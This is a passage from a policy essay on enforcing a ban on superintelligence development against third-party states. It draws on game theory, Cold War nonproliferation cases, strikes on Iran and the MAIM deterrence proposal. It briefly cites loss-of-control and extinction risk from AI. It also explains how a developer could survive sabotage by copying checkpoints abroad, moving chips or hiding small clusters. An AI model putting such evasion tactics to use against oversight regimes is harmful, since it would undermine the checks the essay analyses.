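| UAE | American client and host | Chips, operators, military protection | Investment, bases, a large customer |
| Saudi Arabia | American client and host | Chips, arms, military protection | Investment, oil, a large customer |
| France | American ally | Chips | Security Council veto, European support |
| South Korea | American ally and host | Chips, troops | Memory factories, a base near China |
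| China's AI partners | Mostly Chinese customers | Models, equipment, loans | Influence, new markets |

None of the candidates resembles North Korea, and nearly all of those with money and large numbers of chips are on the American side. In a joint campaign, Washington would have to restrain far more of its own clients than Beijing would. China would mainly have to restrain its own developers and decide what they could publish. That imbalance would make the agreement harder to sell in Washington, but the United States also has the best means of restraining its clients.

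So far, the United States and China are recruiting partners against each other. China promises easier technology exports to members of its new AI organization. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times story summarized in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

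### When it pays to shelter a client

Suppose each great power has one client with a forbidden project. Each can restrain its client or shelter it from the other. Let *g* be what a power gains by sheltering its client, in money, influence or use of the finished model. Let *r* be what it loses in the rivalry if the other power shelters a project. Let *h* be the harm it expects from any one project, whoever owns it, through an accident, misuse or loss of control. If both restrain their clients, each scores zero. One power's results are then:

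| | The rival restrains its client | The rival shelters its client |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains its own** | 0 | −r − h |
| **It shelters its own** | g − h | g − r − 2h |

Sheltering a client changes a power's result by *g* − *h*, whatever the rival does. A power therefore does better by sheltering whenever the gain from the client (*g*) exceeds the harm expected from that client's project (*h*). Yet both powers would do better if both restrained their clients, as long as *g* is less than *r* + 2*h*.

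For example, take *g* = 3, *r* = 4 and *h* = 1. Each power gains 2 by sheltering its client, so both do it, and both end up with −3 instead of zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If *h* rises to 5, sheltering leaves a power 2 worse off whatever its rival does, so both restrain their clients without a treaty.

A shared fear of AI can therefore solve the problem only if each power fears its own client's AI as well as its rival's. A government that worries only about its rival's clients has a high *r* and a low *h*, the combination that produces the dilemma. American officials could easily make this mistake by convincing themselves that a data center run by OpenAI in Abu Dhabi was safe while an identical one with Chinese operators was reckless.

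If fear is not enough, repeated dealings between the powers help. Each can warn that if the other shelters a client once, it will shelter its own from then on. In the first example, a power that cheats would gain 2 once and lose 3 in every later round. Restraint is worthwhile if each power values the next round at least 40 percent as much as the present one. But the warning works only if the other side can detect the cheating, and it loses its force if a government expects superintelligence to settle the rivalry for good.

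The sums also change if a single catastrophe would destroy everything, because it cannot happen twice. Suppose each project has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe that costs *L*. Sheltering a client then adds this much expected harm:

- *q* × *L* if the rival restrains its client
- *q* × (1 − *q*) × *L* if the rival shelters its client

With *q* at 50 percent and *L* at 10, the added harm from sheltering a client is 5 if the rival restrains its own client and 2.5 if it does not. A power that would gain 3 from its client should therefore restrain it in the first case and shelter it in the second. Mutual restraint and mutual sheltering can then both last, and which one prevails depends on what each side believes about the other. Independent monitoring is most valuable in this situation, and the vetoes removed it in the nuclear cases.

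If *L* is human extinction, as MIRI fears, even the smaller figure should outweigh almost any gain, unless a government thinks catastrophe is nearly certain anyway. Trump and Xi do not yet talk as if they believe this. Asia Times reported that in July 2026, while confirming that he would discuss AI with Xi, President Trump said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win".

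### How rivals cooperated against the spread of the bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same choice over nuclear weapons, and both restrained their clients for long periods. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain this with a game-theoretic model, historical records and data on how the superpowers treated states that refused to join the NPT or broke its rules. They argue that the treaty combined a bargain with a cartel. Most states gave up the bomb willingly, provided that others did too. The superpowers coerced the few that still wanted it, which was feasible only because there were so few.

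Each superpower also had a selfish reason to stop its own allies from getting the bomb. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear program until 1959, but China had become a hostile neighbor by the time it tested a bomb in 1964. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews by historians and political scientists, quotes Coe and Vaynman on these "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies". In the model above, the superpowers had learned that *g* was small or even negative.

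Soviet and American cooperation could be direct. In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the report, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test did not take place. South Africa still built six bombs in secret later, and dismantled them around 1990.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the Maddux and Macdonald forum, doubts that fear of new nuclear states was the main cause of this cooperation. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American cities, which made Washington far more eager to stabilize the rivalry and avoid being dragged into war by an ally. Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. If Nuti is right, cooperation against third parties came out of a broader settlement between the rivals. For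 AI, this would support MIRI's sequence, in which the United States and China first limit themselves and only then put pressure on others.

Coe and Vaynman's argument about motives fits AI less well. A bomb made France more independent of Washington, but a data center full of Nvidia chips keeps Abu Dhabi dependent on Washington for replacements, software and engineers. This dependence makes such a client easier to restrain than France was, but it also gives Washington less to fear from the client's success. That would change if the client approached superintelligence, which might free it from its patron altogether, but by then Washington might have little time to act.

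Only a handful of countries outside the United States and China could soon afford a frontier project, so a cartel would have few governments to coerce. But *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, an article in *International Security*, warns that supplier cartels become harder to maintain as competition between great powers intensifies. Two dominant powers led the nuclear cartel, and they had already been through their most dangerous crises.

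### How Washington stopped South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s. The United States had decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. American officials discovered the program in 1974, partly because South Korea was trying to buy a French plant to extract plutonium. Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, a collection of declassified documents, reports that an American diplomat calculated the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year. That would have been enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

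South Korea wanted an American loan for its second power reactor more than it wanted the plant France was selling. In 1975, two White House aides described a proposal to warn Seoul that the plant could endanger the loan. Canada, which was also selling South Korea a reactor, pressed Seoul to ratify the NPT, which it did that April. Lodal and Elliott informed Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* that France had said it would not object to losing the sale if someone repaid the roughly $4 million its company had already spent.

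The South Koreans resisted at first, and their acting foreign minister complained that Japan was building the same kind of plant. But by January 1976 Park had ended the French talks, and that December he suspended the weapons program under heavy American pressure, according to a CIA report described in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. The effort took about two years, far less time than the pressure on Iran.

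In Taiwan, the United States relied on close inspection. It confronted the government in 1976, 1977 and 1978 over secret work on plutonium and uranium, and sent its own experts into the laboratories. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) quotes Premier Chiang Ching-kuo's complaint that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear program.

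The CIA also recruited Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's main nuclear laboratory. In January 1988 it took him and his family out of the country, and American officials soon found that Taiwan had broken its earlier promises by having a facility for handling radioactive fuel. They made Taiwan dismantle the facility and close a Canadian-supplied research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. The United States acted privately and never challenged the program in international bodies, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019).

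These cases are better precedents for stopping an AI project in the UAE or South Korea than the sanctions on Iran and North Korea are. A patron can send inspectors into its client's facilities, while an enemy has to rely on satellite images of tunnel entrances. The patron can also offer the client something in return for stopping. In Taiwan's case, Washington was also trying to improve relations with Beijing, which would have regarded a Taiwanese bomb as a serious threat. It restrained its client partly to reassure a rival, much as each power would have to do under an AI agreement.

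### Why patrons' pressure works, and when clients relapse

Scholars disagree about which kind of pressure worked on American allies. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* uses the history of West Germany to argue that security guarantees may not be enough. The patron may have to threaten to withdraw its protection, and it must also promise to keep protecting a client that complies. Miller's (2016) review of the article, *Article Review 50*, notes that twelve of America's 27 Cold War clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite American protection. Miller finds the West German case convincing but asks how many troops and what other measures it takes to reassure a nervous ally.

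Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that if a country wants a bomb because it fears losing American protection, threatening to withdraw that protection may strengthen its resolve. He thinks a patron does better to use the client's economic and technological dependence, as Washington did with South Korea's reactor loan. But he considers South Korea an easy target because its program was at an early stage, and he notes that both South Korea and Taiwan returned to suspicious work after Washington had penalized them. He thinks it is easier to prevent a government's interest in nuclear weapons than to end it later.

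Lanoszka's argument is encouraging for AI because the likely clients depend heavily on American technology, and Washington could threaten to withhold chips without threatening to leave a country defenseless. If China joined the agreement, the client could not simply turn to Huawei, just as South Korea could not turn to France once Paris was willing to give up the sale. The relapses are less encouraging, because a government that kept its chips and engineers could resume training a model within weeks. Taiwan, by contrast, had still not separated any plutonium when American officials caught it in 1988, twelve years after the 1976 confrontation.

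Compensation would also cost far more. The $4 million the French company had spent is worth about $25 million today. Soliman puts the cost of one gigawatt of computing capacity at $30 billion to $50 billion, more than a thousand times as much. The coalition would not have to repay all of it, since MIRI's draft would let monitored data centers keep running approved models, but investors would have paid for that capacity expecting to use it for AI development that the agreement forbids.

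Unequal treatment would also cause resentment, as it did when South Korea complained about Japan. Japan eventually kept its ability to extract plutonium, while South Korea's agreements with Washington still forbid it. An Emirati government that saw Saudi Arabia or France treated more gently would resent it too, and would have a good reason to continue its AI project in secret.

### The programs that Washington tolerated

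The United States was less strict with clients it needed more. It discovered Israel's secret reactor in 1960 and spent much of the next decade asking for inspections and for Israel's signature on the NPT. In 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir privately agreed that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and that Washington would stop pressing it to sign. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the Maddux and Macdonald forum, suggests that the United States could have made its sale of Phantom fighter jets conditional on Israel's signature, and probably would have gone further if Israel had mattered less to its strategy.

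Pakistan's case shows how quickly a patron's priorities can change. In April 1979, President Carter cut off aid because of Pakistan's enrichment program. That December, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for weapons to the Afghans fighting them. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said that although Washington still objected to the nuclear program, "we will now set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration arranged $3.2 billion in new aid. Congress later required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and presidents did so through 1989. In 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President Bush refused to certify this, and the aid stopped.

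The United States kept pressing both countries not to test or display their weapons, and Bell counts the deals that kept the arsenals of Israel, Pakistan and South Africa out of sight as successes. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal, and Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, after India had tested several. Limiting the damage this way made sense for nuclear weapons, because a state that cannot test or deploy them gets less use from them. It would do less for AI, because a client could promise never to announce or sell its most powerful model and still use it secretly to design a better one.

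Tolerating Pakistan's nuclear program also had consequences outside Pakistan. The Khan network grew out of Pakistan's enrichment program and was already supplying Iran while Pakistan was still receiving American aid. The United States did not approve of Khan's sales, and he might have found customers even if Washington had kept up the pressure. Still, Iran and North Korea, which MIRI cites as examples of suppression, got much of their enrichment technology from a client whose program the United States had decided to overlook. The work of a sheltered AI project could spread far more easily, because its files could be published or stolen.

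American attitudes toward allies' nuclear programs may be softening again. *Friendly Proliferation*, a CSIS study, draws on interviews with 42 experts at American universities and think tanks about letting allies acquire nuclear weapons. Half opposed the idea, but 19 said opinion had become more favorable over the previous five to ten years. Supporters mostly wanted allies to carry more of the burden of deterring China. Those who knew the most about nuclear weapons were the least supportive. These were not officials' views, but they show how rivalry with China can make an ally's dangerous weapons look useful, and the same reasoning would apply to an ally's AI.

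If Washington sheltered a project in the Gulf, Beijing would have few good ways to stop it. China does not control the supply of Nvidia chips, and Washington could block any decision by the Executive Council. Beijing could punish the UAE by cutting trade, but the UAE would still have American protection. Beijing could also stop restraining its own clients, but that would probably end the agreement. MIRI's draft would allow force as a last resort, but the United States keeps aircraft and troops at Al Dhafra, an air base near Abu Dhabi. A Chinese attack on a nearby data center would risk war between the two powers that were supposed to enforce the ban together.

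## Sabotage and air strikes when sanctions fail

MIRI's plan would use force against AI projects that neither sanctions nor a patron's pressure can stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that treaty members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes this line. The post on non-member states counts the repeated sabotage of Iran's program as part of the model, and Article XII of the draft agreement sets out rules for sabotaging an AI project.

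Any member with credible evidence that a government or company was developing superintelligence, or was about to, could attack the project. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive attacks. The Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards, so the attacker would not need permission. The attacker could not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a target outside the agreement would have made no such promise.

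Scher and colleagues cite three precedents: the Stuxnet computer worm, the June 2025 air strikes on Iran, and the December 1998 bombing of Iraq after Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The Iraqi case is a poor argument for air strikes, because Iraq then kept the inspectors out for nearly four years. Without inspections, other governments came to believe that Iraq still had weapons programs it had already abandoned.

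### What force did to Iran's program

The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, though neither has admitted it. The worm infected the control systems at Natanz and changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while hiding the changes from the operators. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, which fits MIRI's figure of 11 percent. It replaced them within months and had roughly twice as many centrifuges by 2013. Outsiders don't know how many of the removed machines the worm destroyed, because these early models often broke on their own.

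The strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel attacked first, and nine days later American aircraft dropped 12 bunker-buster bombs on Fordow, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. An Israeli ambassador quoted in CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* said the attacks killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists.

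How long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program is disputed. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that a leaked American assessment put the delay at "maybe a few months" and that President Trump rejected it. Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* describes a later estimate that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards, a delay of about six months.

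The estimate had not changed by May 2026, two months into the next war. That war began on February 28 with strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and went well beyond the targeted action that Article XII describes. American forces mostly hit conventional military targets. Attacks on nuclear sites focused on places where Iran might turn uranium into a weapon, according to a satellite analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post. Few other nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach, and officials considered sending ground troops to get it.

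David Albright, a former inspector, takes a more favorable view. In Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), he calls the campaign "very successful" and says the old centrifuge program no longer exists. He also thinks the deaths of so many scientists make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Satellite evidence partly supports him, since by August it showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment. But after the 2025 strikes, Iran had continued building at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that it had announced as a centrifuge factory.

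The missing stockpile remains the strongest argument against relying on force. *The Iran War*, from the Belfer Center, points out that the 2015 deal had removed 97 percent of Iran's enriched uranium. As far as anyone knows, the bombing removed none of the uranium, and it ended the inspections. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November Iran refused even to discuss bringing inspectors back to the bombed sites while Trump was threatening further attacks.

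### Attacking before the target can hit back

The United States never attacked North Korea's nuclear program, although it came close in 1994. Seoul lies about 50 kilometers from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. North Korea then had enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most. Ordinary artillery was the program's main protection until it could produce a weapon, and North Korea now has nuclear missiles as well.

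Iran had no such protection in June 2025, but by 2026 it had found a way to hurt its attackers by choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 percent of the world's oil. Striking early is therefore least risky, before the target has a weapon or some other way to hurt the attacker. Israel's destruction of a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 is probably the best example. The reactor had not started up, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it.

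Early action is harder to justify, however, because the evidence is weaker. American intelligence still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. An AI coalition would have even less evidence, since it has no agreed way to estimate how far a project is from superintelligence. But if it waited for certainty, it might act too late, because the target's ability to retaliate might improve with its models. A project close to superintelligence could already have AI capable of attacking power grids or banks.

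Some possible targets can already retaliate. France has nuclear weapons, and South Korea could stop supplying the memory that the coalition's own chips need. The governments that a coalition could attack at little risk are mostly poor ones without a powerful ally, and few of those could pay for a frontier project.

### The drones that hit Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, nobody had used physical weapons against the public cloud before. The drones were Shaheds, which analysts usually price at $20,000 to $50,000 each, about a millionth of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI cluster.

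Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from putting out fires. Cloud companies protect customers by running several separate data centers in one region, expecting a fire or power cut to affect only one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, so this protection failed. Payment and banking services went down. At the end of April, Amazon's Emirati and Bahraini regions still could not run customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year.

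The attacks do not seem to have changed the Gulf's AI plans much. Soliman found that governments there kept their projects, and RUSI notes that they still have the cheap energy and state money that attracted data centers. RUSI thinks Iran wanted to make supporting the United States more damaging and to disrupt daily life. Iran was probably not trying to end an AI project, so the attacks show that data centers are easy to hit but provide very little evidence about whether hitting them would stop a determined developer.

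It also shows that the coalition would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. MIRI's draft would gather coalition members' AI chips into registered facilities, where they would be easier to monitor but also easier for an enemy to find.

### Why a destroyed data center need not end a project

Hardware often fails during large training runs, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the unfinished model and the data needed to resume training. In a common setup, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 5.6 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that abroad in about 75 minutes. A developer who sent a checkpoint abroad every few hours would lose only a few hours of training progress to an air strike.

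The developer would still need chips to continue. Suppose a strike destroys 1,000 H100s when they are two-thirds of the way through a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Another 1,000 chips, rented or held in reserve, could finish the run in about ten days, while 100 would take more than three months. A strike might also leave some chips intact, since it can shut down a data center by cutting its power or cooling. A government that expected an attack could move the chips beforehand, because 1,000 H100s in their servers fit in one large truck.

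| | Iran's nuclear program | A third-party AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment an attack can destroy | Centrifuges, which Iran knows how to make | Chips, which almost no third party can make |
| Product that may survive | Uranium, buried in a few places | Weights, copied to any number of places |
| What the project needs to resume | A few hundred centrifuges | Replacement chips |

Force should work better against AI than it did against Iran in one important respect. If the coalition had already closed the market for new and rented chips, a developer that lost a large cluster might be unable to replace it. The developer would still have the saved weights but could not train them much further. Without chip controls, force would only cause a delay, as it did in Iran. Force would also do little against a small cluster that nobody could find or training spread across several sites.

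### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument for threatening AI projects with sabotage concerns the great powers themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers. The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on preventing a rival's success rather than on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

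Hendrycks and colleagues do not extend this system to terrorists and "small pariah states", for which they recommend chip tracking, better security for model weights and safeguards in the models themselves. Their proposals leave out most of the likely third parties, such as the UAE and South Korea, which are neither superpowers nor pariahs.

MIRI shares the aim of stopping dangerous projects but doubts that MAIM would deter them. Such a threat works only if the attacker can see when the target crosses a forbidden line and can do enough damage to outweigh what the target would gain by crossing it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems at once. MIRI objects that a developer could approach that line in small steps, or cross it and finish before anyone responded. MIRI also thinks sabotage would only slow a developer down, since the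 developer could return to its last good checkpoint. The essay gives a firsthand account of several war games in which teams sabotaged each other without ever halting AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that a threat can be useful without being precise or certain to succeed. A developer who fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, and heavy protection reveals the developer's intentions to everyone else. They also argue that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily. This is a fair point about the largest clusters, but not about a cluster of 1,000 chips. A commercial data center already operates in a former mine in Norway, cooled with water from a fjord.

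A third party would be easier to threaten than a superpower, because it is weaker and the other great power would have promised not to defend it. MIRI also recommends drawing the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see. But an early line makes the threat less believable, because few governments would expect Washington or Beijing to start a war over an unregistered container of chips.

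### Force as a threat behind sanctions

The threat of air strikes can strengthen sanctions even if nobody carries it out. A government that expects an attack can't wait for the coalition to give up on sanctions, and other countries may accept costly sanctions to avoid an attack. Fear of an Israeli attack on Iran probably helped persuade European governments to adopt their oil embargo in 2012, and the threat of a strike on Yongbyon preceded the 1994 deal with North Korea.

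The earlier comparison between supervised access and a country's own project can also show how sanctions and force reinforce each other. Count AI's commercial value as 1, so that access is again worth 0.8 and success, with its strategic prize, is worth 10. Suppose the project has an even chance of success if left alone. If the coalition has a chance *d* of stopping the project, going ahead pays when

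0.5 × (1 − d) × 10 > 0.8.

To deter this country by sabotage alone, the coalition would need at least an 84 percent chance of stopping it. If being stopped also brought sanctions that cost the country 2, the condition would become

0.5 × (1 − d) × 10 − 2d > 0.8,

and a 60 percent chance would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they support MIRI's point that a country which expects an enormous prize will not be deterred by a modest risk of sabotage.

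Attacks can also make the surviving program harder to stop. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret effort to enrich uranium, and outsiders learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI developer could hide much faster by splitting its chips among ordinary buildings. It could also seek a great power's protection, perhaps by inviting a company from that country to run its data center, so that any attack would hit that power's citizens and property.

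The threat of air strikes also makes inspections harder, and the coalition would need inspections to know whom to threaten. A government that expects air strikes has good reason to keep its data centers secret, as Iran has with its uranium. To get access for inspectors, the coalition would probably have to promise not to attack any site they could visit freely, and both great powers would have to keep that promise even when they disliked what the inspectors found.
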